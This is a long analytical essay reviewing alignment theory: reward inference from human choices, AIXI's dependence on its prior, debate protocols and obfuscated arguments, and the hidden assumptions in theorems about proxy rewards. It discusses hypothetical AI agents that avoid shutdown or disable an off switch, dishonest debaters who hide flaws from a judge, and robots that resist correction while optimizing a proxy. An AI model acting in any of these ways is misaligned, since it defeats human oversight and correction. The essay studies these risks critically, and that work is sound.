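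The scale matters when an AI combines choices made with different values of β. Suppose Ann picks A over B 88% of the time, so her β × d is about 2, and Ben picks B over A 73% of the time, so his is about 1. If both have the same β, A is better overall, because Ann gains twice as much from it as Ben loses. If Ann's β is 4 and Ben's is 0.5, both within the range in the table, Ann gains only 0.5 from A and Ben loses 2, so B is better. The same problem can arise with one person who chooses carefully at work and hastily in shops.

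This is a practical problem for developers who train language models on human judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model assumes all annotators choose in the same way, although they differ in expertise, attention and values.

Known payments can fix the scale. In a choice model from *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), people weigh known payments against costs that only they know, and β multiplies both. Suppose someone offers Ann one unit of money to choose B, and she then chooses A 73% of the time instead of 88%. Then β × d is 2 and β × (d − 1) is 1, so β is 1 and d is 2. This measures her preference in money, but it doesn't show whether money is worth as much to her as to Ben. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead asks people whether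 an answer meets a fixed standard, and proves that two such standards are enough to fix both the rewards and the noise in its model.

The sign of the rewards can be ambiguous in ordinary data too. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates rewards from crowdworkers whose β can be anywhere from −1 to 1. It normalizes the rewards to fix their scale, but reversing the sign of every reward and every worker's β would fit the data equally well and preserve the normalization. Something else has to rule this out, such as the assumption that most workers are trying to answer correctly.

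### What a correct model leaves open

Even an observer who knows exactly how a person plans may be unable to recover the rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The observer knows the weight λ of that bonus, the discount factor γ, and the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. The rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

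R(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states),

where v can be any function of the state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns only 30 independent numbers, and 10 remain free. The reason is that people may choose an action for what it gives them now or for where it leads, and their choices reflect only the total.

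Cao and colleagues prove that a second set of observations usually removes this freedom, except for a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The second set must come from an agent with the same rewards but a different discount factor, or from a sufficiently different environment. It would be hard to find two people with identical rewards and different patience, so observing one person in several environments seems more practical.

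If nothing about the environment changes, the free numbers are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterize the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational policy, and all of them rank policies in the same way in the environment where the observer collected the data. The ranking can change in a new one. Suppose a walk leads to sun or rain with equal probability, and the observer can tell only that the walk is worth 5 on average:

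| Reward for sun | Reward for rain | Average at 50% sun | Average at 90% sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

An AI that learned from walks in the first climate has no basis for choosing among the three in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be essentially arbitrary wherever the transition probabilities have changed. Their result requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out, not just on the action. Data from enough environments may solve the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a learned reward carries over to new environments if the training environments differ in the right way, even when the observer can't fully identify the reward.

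Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations. If people compare stretches of behaviour of any length and make Boltzmann errors with a known β, unlimited data determine the reward for everything that can happen. People who never make errors reveal less. If someone picks A over B 88% of the time, we can infer how strongly she prefers A, but if she always picks A, we learn only that she prefers it. The result therefore depends on the exact form of the errors, and real errors are unlikely to match it.

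### When the model of the human is wrong

A wrong model of a person's irrationality can harm reward inference more than the irrationality itself. In simulations from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), wrongly assuming that a person was Boltzmann-rational did much more damage than any difference between biases did when the algorithm knew the person's bias. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a nearby reward without knowing about another one further away. An algorithm that assumed she was a Boltzmann planner inferred that the nearby reward couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

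Two groups have studied how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the inferred reward, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that a model arbitrarily close to the truth can still produce a very large error. The proof requires a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. The paper then proves that if both the model and the real behaviour are "strongly log-concave", the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/κ times the divergence between the two, where κ measures how sharply choices respond to the reward. Roughly, log-concavity requires that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The condition is natural, but the paper gives a simple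 navigation problem that violates it.

The error bound shrinks in proportion to the error in the model, but it can be very loose. For a person whose discount factor differs from the assumed one, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, this comes to 8.9 nats. Someone who always takes the same action diverges by only 1.4 nats from someone who picks among the four at random, so the guarantee permits almost any behavior.

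Their experiments are more encouraging. In small grids and in the game Lunar Lander, the error in the reward fell steadily as the model approached the simulated person's behaviour. It also fell when they imitated ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. But in each test the algorithm had to infer only a single number, such as the location of the landing pad, so the ambiguities that Cao and colleagues describe could hardly arise. Hong and colleagues' theory also assumes that these ambiguities are absent.

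Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that for Boltzmann-rational agents, among others, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities can make the learned reward very different from the true one.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure error in the inferred reward. Suppose β is 1 and a person picks A over B 50.5% of the time, so that A is better by 0.02. If the model is off by one percentage point, the algorithm infers that B is better by 0.02. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward parameters, so they would count this as a tiny error. Skalse and Abate compare how rewards rank policies and ignore their overall size, so they would count it as a complete reversal. The mistake loses the person only 0.02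 in reward where the observer collected the data, but the loss could be far larger in a new environment that amplifies small disagreements, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

The result about discounting has a similar explanation. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.9 per year, so a loan that pays 900 now and costs 1,000 next year is worth nothing to her, and she accepts such loans half the time. An observer who assumes 0.91 values the loan at 900 − 910 = −10 and has to conclude that she gets a reward of 10 from borrowing. If most things she cares about are worth about 1, this mistaken reward will far outweigh them. The error is 0.01 times the deferred amount, so it is at most 0.05 if she never defers more than 5. The theorem sets no limit on deferred amounts relative to everything else. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative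 results, but it is difficult to make sure that the true reward is still among them.

### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the human planner. They simulated people with five kinds of bias, then measured how much reward an AI would get by planning with the inferred rewards. On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming it was optimal or Boltzmann-rational (noisily optimal). Both assumptions failed when they were wrong about whether the simulated person acted noisily.

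This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the method makes its own assumptions. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an early version either starts from a planner close to noisy rationality or learns the planner from tasks whose rewards are already known. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team found it difficult to learn general biases without such prior knowledge.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) relies entirely on examples with known rewards, which it uses to train a model to infer rewards directly from behaviour. An experimenter could create such examples by telling people what to aim for and paying them for success. The method would then assume that people adopt the goal they are given, and that their mistakes in the experiment resemble those they make when pursuing their own goals. The second assumption is riskier, since people may plan quite differently for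 a points score than for their health.

Using several kinds of feedback can also help. In simulations and a user study, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimated a separate β for each kind, such as demonstrations, comparisons and presses of an emergency stop. This improved the inferred rewards even when people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. Overestimating β was especially harmful, because it makes each choice look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose A's reward is either 1 higher or 1 lower than B's. When a person chooses A, the odds that A is better are multiplied by e^β. If the true β is 0.5, the choice is weak evidence, at 1.6 to 1. An algorithm that assumes a β of 4 treats it as 55 to 1, so one accidental choice of A could lead it to conclude that A is better.

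*MAVRL* (2026) jointly learns a shared reward and a separate error model for each kind of feedback, and reports better rewards and more robust policies on several benchmarks. But adding kinds of feedback doesn't by itself rule out the reversed explanation, because the opposite reward still fits if the algorithm can give every kind a negative β. Ruling it out requires assuming that, for at least one kind of feedback, people usually mean what they indicate.

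Other recent methods relax the assumption that the noise in people's choices is constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still getting better at the task. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the rationality parameter β vary from one comparison to the next, so that judgements distorted by a bias count for less. But someone or something has to decide which judgements are biased.

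### Can evidence about people justify the assumptions?

The impossibility theorem depends on a hypothesis space that contains every function from rewards to policies, including planners that ignore rewards altogether. The one-line proof uses one of these planners, but excluding them would not be enough, because a planner that always picks the lowest reward responds to rewards and also fits Maria's behaviour. The observer must also assume something about how choices depend on rewards, though Skalse and Abate (2022) show that a weak assumption can be enough. Suppose an algorithm assumes Boltzmann rationality, while the real person takes the best action in each state most often and every other action with some nonzero probability. With unlimited data and a correct model of the environment and the discount factor, the algorithm still learns a reward function with the same optimal policies as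 the person's true reward function.

The theorem is therefore best read as proving that some assumption about planning is necessary, but it gives no reason to think the assumption must be strong. The assumption that the best action is the most common one is sometimes false, because people trying to stop smoking may still smoke more often than they abstain.

We can ask how large a bias would have to be to reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a person with a β of 1 chooses dessert over fruit 88% of the time. Let d be how much better dessert is for her than fruit, and let b be how much temptation adds to dessert's pull without making it better for her. We can infer from her choices only that d + b = 2. If b is at most 1, dessert is better for her by at least 1. If b could be 3, fruit might be better by 1. The inferred preference has the right sign as long as b is smaller than the logarithm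 of the odds, which is 0.2 for a choice she makes 55% of the time, 2 at 88%, and 4.6 at 99%. An AI could use this rule to decide when to ask instead of inferring. But the rule would not protect against an addiction, where the bias can be large enough to produce a 99% choice.

Experiments can measure some biases of this kind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing human participants' beliefs about an AI agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Someone who thinks a robot is agile may favour a risky shortcut that she would reject if she thought the robot was clumsy. An algorithm that is given her beliefs can correct for this.

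Such experiments need a starting assumption too, for instance that participants want the outcome they say they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this "normative", because no amount of observation can establish them. They compare the problem to David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. In practice, it is hard to doubt that people who are paid for a high score are mostly trying to get one. An observer who assumes this can learn a great deal from experiments about how people plan.

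Evidence helps less when people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the dessert lover regrets her choice every morning and defends it every evening, measuring b requires deciding which judgement to trust.

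Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help. In an example from the same paper, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is better. She makes the same move in both cases, but the two rewards are opposites. If Alice were a program, one could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is high or when it is low. But one would first have to know that the variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

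## Do proofs that assume unlimited computation apply to bounded systems?

More computing power would not help the observer in the previous section, because several explanations fit everything a person does. Other theorems are proved only for agents with unlimited computation.

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as an idealized agent that could do well in any environment without knowing in advance which one it was in. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. An environment whose shortest program is n bits long gets a prior weight of about 2^−n. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

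No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly, but researchers have approximated them. Hutter described a version that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, although a length limit of 100 bits still leaves more than 10^30 candidates. Joel Veness and colleagues later built a practical program that used a much smaller family of prediction models and sampled possible futures at random. It learned simple games such as tic-tac-toe.

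Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a computable policy can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Their proof stores AIXI's first k actions in a table and ignores the rest, which matter little if the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the total weight. But if the agent can observe 256 different things at each step, the table for those 44 steps needs more than 10^103 entries, which is too many for anyone to build.

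### The choice of machine

The score depends far more on the prior. The length of a program varies with the universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that runs it. This hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, since switching machines changes the bound on its errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and someone picks an arbitrary computable policy for AIXI to follow. They choose a machine that puts about 99% of the prior weight on a world where any departure from the policy brings zero reward forever. Until AIXI departs, this world produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture of environments, so no evidence lowers its weight. Departing is worth at most about 0.01. AIXI therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 from it, even if another action would bring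 a reward of 1 at every step.

Such a machine need not make ordinary programs much longer. In this example, it adds only about 7 bits. A predictor would make at most a few more errors because of those bits, whereas AIXI may never recover. The arbitrary policy could also be "never touch the off switch", so whether AIXI disables its off switch can depend on the choice of machine.

AIXI's prior includes every computable world, so it satisfies realizability if the real world is computable, but this does not make AIXI explore. Adding exploration helps, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts for a while as though one randomly drawn hypothesis were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent with a convergence guarantee has to take actions it believes are probably very harmful or dangerous.

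*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a prior over all universal machines yields the same class of predictors as choosing one machine, so averaging over machines does not settle the matter either.

### Brute force and incentives

Ngo objects that optimal policies differ in kind from intelligence, and this objection also applies to AIXI's search through every program. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Few people would study that machine to learn how a mind works. Leike and Hutter's near-optimal policy is the same kind of table.

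Turner's reply that an agent need not be optimal to see a reason to avoid shutdown also applies to proofs that assume unlimited computation, because studying the unlimited case can reveal incentives. Similarly, a beginner who can't predict a chess grandmaster's opening can still predict that the grandmaster won't allow checkmate in two moves.

This reply works when the advantage is easy to find, as it is for the off-switch agent in the opening section, which only has to compare 10p with k. But if some convoluted sequence of a million actions would give an agent unlimited power, most optimal agents would carry it out, and this would tell us almost nothing about an agent with no practical way to find the sequence. Theorists who draw a lesson from unlimited search should therefore say how much search an agent must be able to do for the lesson to apply.

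### Debate between perfect debaters

Debate researchers have tried to remove this idealization from their own work. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue about a question before a human judge, with each rewarded for winning. Their central hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

"AI safety via debate" supports its proposal with a theorem about a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer only questions that can be solved in polynomial time. If optimal debaters argue before it, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

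For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2^100. She states a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong, so Bob picks that half and Alice splits it again. After 100 choices they reach one of the roughly 10^30 numbers in the range, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

But Bob has to know which half is wrong. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of n bits. Going from 100 to 1,000 bits therefore increases the steps from about 10^15 to about 10^150, while the number of choices in the debate rises only from 100 to 1,000. The judge's task is easy because the theorem assumes that the debaters can do the counting.

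Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and acknowledge that no practical system can play optimally. Small imperfections can add up quickly. Suppose Alice's lie is always in just one half, and Bob has to pick the right half 100 times in a row. If he is right 99% of the time, he gets all 100 choices right only 37% of the time.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found a worse problem when they ran debates about physics between people (*Debate update*, 2020). A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. They call this an obfuscated argument.

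They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and almost any claim the judge checks will be true.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest side has a short proof that the primality test works. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. When an honest argument is long and depends on every step, a dishonest opponent can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If a 1,000-step argument contains one error and nobody knows where, the judge has to check 500 steps for an even chance of finding it.

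The PSPACE result therefore does not hold when the debaters have limited computation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can then trust essentially only what the honest debater could verify with its own resources.

### Shorter debates, longer transcripts

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) recover a guarantee for a smaller class of problems. One debater writes out its whole argument, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

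In exchange, the argument must have a written form of polynomial length that people could check step by step, and the debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately. A polynomial length can still be impractical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form people can judge. For example, if the length rises from n to n^4, an argument of 1,000 steps becomes one of a trillion steps.

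When human judgement is partly random, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that changing the probability of every human answer by at most x changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kx. The number of judgements then grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

The number of judgements doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it is large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one dispute. Better constants might reduce this figure a great deal. The team also checked a version of this theorem in Lean, but that check can't establish whether real questions have a small K.

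### Arguments that tolerate mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking problems into parts without writing everything out. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice earns a reward by identifying a probability that is too high or too low.

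Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten and neither debater knows which it is. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw among ten parts again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01, so she gains very little from an error she can't locate.

The same problem can affect an honest argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on all ten. Bob can still assign each 90% and deny the conclusion, and Alice can again expose only small errors. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

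Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who knows the answers to her subclaims can win with a stable argument. They also prove that an honest Bob, using computation comparable to Alice's, can win on average against a dishonest Alice whether or not her argument is stable. The stability assumption therefore fails in a good way, because the judge may reject true claims but Alice still doesn't benefit from dishonesty on average.

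The amounts of computation called "comparable" can differ by a large factor, because the bound on Bob's computation includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and 10^89 for 99. The stability condition was also hard to state correctly. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and three of the paper's authors later found and corrected the error.

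Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case she loses, or challenge one of its subclaims. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the studies of a drug support it, and that the majority decides. If most of the studies are actually against the drug, at least a quarter of those she counts as supportive are not. If Bob challenges one of the studies she counts as supportive, chosen at random, he has at least a 25% chance of catching her.

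With d levels of subclaims, his chance is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d attempts. The table shows this for 99 subclaims per level and three levels, where checking everything would mean checking 970,299 claims:

| What Alice claims at each level | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 1.98 | 8 |
| 66 are true, and a majority is enough | 3.9 | 59 |
| 50 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 |
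| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 99 | 970,299 |

Debate saves a lot of work on questions with much more evidence than needed, but none on arguments that fail if any single step is wrong. Many mathematical proofs are arguments of this kind, at least when broken down in the obvious way.

Unlike the earlier guarantee, which holds on average over questions, this one holds for each question. Honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol needs at least about ρ^d queries if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask for judgements but can't use any structure in how people make them. This lower bound is more informative than another example of a protocol that needs stability, because it shows that theorists can't reduce the number of queries below it just by designing better rules.

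*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses one AI, which commits cryptographically to all its answers before a verifier checks a random sample. According to Li and colleagues, this approach also works only if the conclusion survives a few corrupted answers or the judgements have a special algebraic structure. If a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the answers to be wrong, 59 random checks will find a wrong answer 95% of the time. If one wrong answer is enough to produce a false conclusion, random checks are unlikely to find it.

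### What experiments have tested

Irving and colleagues began with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Li and colleagues say three studies from 2023 and 2024 give some evidence that debate helps certain limited language models judge other models' answers. They also describe a successful method of training models on mathematics, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes that criticism.

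These results suggest that debate can be useful without optimal debaters. They are weaker evidence about obfuscated arguments, since a debater that wins by simpler means does not need to construct one. Some debate researchers think most experiments since 2020 have been too limited to detect the problem. A better test would give debaters questions of similar difficulty, some with many independent pieces of evidence and others with a single long chain of reasoning. If the theory is right, honest debaters should do much better on the questions with independent evidence, and the gap should grow as their opponents learn to hide flaws.

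### Barriers that more computation cannot remove

An impossibility theorem about agents with unlimited computation transfers to real agents more easily than a guarantee does. Unlimited agents can do anything bounded agents can, so if unlimited agents can't reach a goal efficiently, bounded agents can't either.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, uses this reasoning. He models alignment as agreement among N agents, both people and AIs, about M objectives. For each objective, every pair of agents must end up with expected values within ε of each other, with high probability. He proves that in some cases any method of communication needs on the order of

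M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computation. He concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable, and that designers should agree on a small set of objectives instead. His corrigible agent with five ranked objectives follows that advice.

The formula alone does not imply intractability. For one person and one AI with 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, it gives about 27,000 bits if we ignore the constant factor, which is less than four kilobytes. The total becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives, M, does, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. The barrier comes from the number of separate objectives, so it remains when we remove the assumption of unlimited computation.

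The theorem is also a worst-case result, because it proves only that some objectives and prior beliefs require this much communication. Human values may have more structure. For example, all 1,000 objectives might be weighted averages of 20 shared features, such as pain and honesty, with weights that everyone already knows. Agreement about the features would then guarantee agreement about the objectives, and the same formula with M = 20 gives about 530 bits. Training on human writing might also give an AI beliefs much closer to people's than the worst case assumes. Whether human values have such structure is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't settle.

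Nayebi proves a stronger bound that grows with D, the number of possible states, which can be enormous. The bound applies to agents who start with different beliefs, first establish a common prior in a particular way, and change their beliefs by only a limited amount for each bit they receive. The term with D is multiplied by the distance between the agents' initial beliefs, so it disappears if they start with the same beliefs.

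For bounded agents that learn by sampling, Nayebi describes a case in which the number of samples grows exponentially with D, but the agents' prior beliefs differ by only about e^−D. With D = 50 states, that is about 2 × 10^−22, so even before the agents learn anything more, their expected values for any objective scored from 0 to 1 are almost identical. Finding such a difference matters only if the agents must agree about the rare event itself, for instance because it would be a catastrophe. Designers could then make the event a separate objective and test it directly, as he recommends for safety-critical situations, but only if they have anticipated it.

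## How should a theory paper report what its result depends on?

Readers often have to reread a theorem's proof to find out what the theorem depends on. Skalse and colleagues left out a condition that another paper supplied four years later, and Nayebi's abstract mentions average error although his theorem requires a bound on the largest error. Authors know their own proofs best, so they could report these requirements with less effort than anyone else would need to discover them.

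Conferences already ask for part of this. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, rejects any submission that lacks its checklist. Authors must answer on the checklist whether the paper provides the full set of assumptions and a complete, correct proof for each theoretical result. They can truthfully answer yes even if half the assumptions are irrelevant and the result depends almost entirely on one of the others.

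The checklist's guidelines on limitations go further. They tell authors to point out strong assumptions and "how robust the results are to violations of these assumptions". NeurIPS (2022) used the same wording, and ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-processing conferences, has a nearly identical item. But authors answer yes, no or not applicable, with one or two sentences of justification. They don't have to go through each assumption, identify which ones affect the result, or state how far each can be relaxed.

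In its guidance on theory papers, NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh the appropriateness of assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. If a whole literature assumes optimal agents, this standard gives reviewers little reason to question the assumption.

### Practices in other fields

Econometricians faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), Edward Leamer complained that economists tried many statistical models and published the one they liked. He estimated the effect of executions on the murder rate under different beliefs about which variables mattered. Some of these beliefs implied that executions deter murder, while others allowed the opposite conclusion. Leamer wanted economists to report how their conclusions varied across plausible assumptions, and to distrust any conclusion that a minor change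 could reverse.

Multiverse analysis, which Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, applies a similar idea to data processing. Researchers make many small choices before they run a test, such as which participants to exclude. In a multiverse analysis, they run the test for every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results.

Neither practice tells a theorist which assumptions to vary. For alignment, Adam Shimi's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* lists six that scientists often make without noticing:

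- the problem has known bounds
- researchers can experiment on the thing they are studying
- they can safely try again after a failure
- its future behaviour resembles an average of what it might do now
- they can study it in isolation
- it responds to interventions in a straightforward way

Shimi argues that powerful optimization undermines all six assumptions. For example, an attacker who reads a secret from a chip's power consumption exploits something that the formal model of the security system left out. Shimi wants researchers to debate the assumptions, though he doesn't insist that they are always false. His list is useful because readers can't tell from a proof what its model omits. Soares and colleagues, for instance, placed the agent's utility function where nothing in the world could alter it, but they don't state this as an assumption anywhere in their proofs.

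### The omitted-attributes theorem

A fuller report could include a table with one row per assumption, stating its role, whether the proof uses it, the weakest known replacement, what happens without it, and the evidence that it holds in real systems. A good test case is the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) on proxy rewards that omit something people value.

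In the model, people care about several attributes of the world. For a video site, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and keeps increasing the proxy towards its maximum.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little further to raise an attribute the objective includes. This needn't be bad, because the gains might outweigh the losses.

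The second theorem identifies when the losses outweigh the gains. For any utility level u, however low, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push people below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true exactly when the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or leaves people below u.

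Suppose two goods, x and y, share a budget of 10, and the proxy counts only x. People start with 5 of each.

| People's utility | At the start | After the robot maximizes x |
|---|---|---|
| ln x + ln y | 3.22 | Falls without limit as y approaches 0 |
| ln x + ln y, with a floor of 1 on y | 3.22 | 2.20 |
| √x + √y, with a floor of 0 on y | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| x + y | 10 | 10 |

The conclusion that people end up worse off holds in the first three rows, but the conclusion that they end up *arbitrarily* worse off holds only in the first, because it requires utility to have no lower limit. That condition is not sufficient, though. If the goods can become negative, x + y also has no lower limit, but the robot does no harm because each unit of x makes up for a lost unit of y.

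Whether people end up worse off also depends on where they started. With a floor of 1, the robot ends with 9 of x and 1 of y. If people started with 0.5 of x and 9.5 of y, their utility rises from 1.56 to 2.20.

The floors limit the loss in the general model too. Since utility increases with every attribute, it can't fall below its value when all of them are at their floors. "Arbitrarily" therefore means that for any loss, there is a possible world with floors low enough to produce it. It doesn't mean that losses in our world are unlimited.

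### Filling in the table

The numbers below refer to the example with logarithmic utility. The entries on evidence are rough judgements, because the theorem doesn't come with measurements.

| Assumption | Role | Does the proof use it? | Weakest known replacement | What happens without it | Evidence in real systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy omits something people value | Substantive | Yes | None in the paper | Loss can be limited: a proxy of 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y leaves utility at −0.01 | Strong: well-being, for example, is hard to measure |
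| Attributes compete for fixed resources | Substantive | Yes | None in the paper | With a floor of 1 on y, people gain if the robot raises the budget above 26 | Good for users' attention, doubtful for a growing economy |
| Good feasible states form a compact set | Substantive | Yes | None: the condition is exact | Harm is no longer certain, as with x + y | Plausible where people can't do without a good |
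| An omitted attribute can fall far enough | Substantive | Yes | A floor low enough for the loss in question | Loss is limited | Mixed: laws or departing users may create a floor |
| More of each attribute is always better | Tractability | Only to show that compactness is necessary | Can be dropped when predicting harm | Harm still follows | Often false, as with room temperature |
| The robot fully optimizes the proxy | Negligibility | Yes | A proxy score too high for any state with utility u | Harm may be small or absent | Weak: developers limit optimization |
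| The proxy never changes | Domain | Yes | None in the paper | People can redirect or stop the robot | Often false, unless the robot resists correction |

The proof doesn't require full optimization, only that the robot get a higher proxy score than is possible in any state with utility u. In the example, a mediocre optimizer can do mild harm, but only a nearly perfect one can do severe harm. Utility must be below 3 once x exceeds 7.22 (72% of the maximum), but x has to exceed 9.90 (99% of the maximum) to push utility below 0.

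The fifth row gives the assumption that people want more of everything, which half the theorem doesn't need. The proof predicts harm by lowering an omitted attribute slightly, raising a counted one, and showing that the proxy score goes up. These steps don't use the assumption, so the prediction also covers people who want a room at 20°C and no warmer, as long as the compactness condition holds.

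Checking the second row reveals a mistake in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration. They present their video site as meeting the theorem's conditions, with a limit of 100 on the sum of the four attributes' squares. The theorem requires that lowering any attribute frees resources, but the square of a negative number grows as the number becomes more negative, so pushing well-being below zero would use up resources. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the robot sets each to about 7.07 and the other two attributes to zero. Total utility is then 14.1 out of a possible 20, so the loss is substantial but limited.

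The last row suggests a possible remedy if people can change the proxy, because they can then choose the goods that are most valuable at the margin. With 8 of x and 2 of y, a small increase in y is worth four times as much as the same increase in x, so they should tell the robot to pursue y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates like this can guarantee improvement until the top attributes are equally valuable at the margin. The guarantee holds only if the robot doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy a lot of an omitted good for a tiny gain, the safest choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

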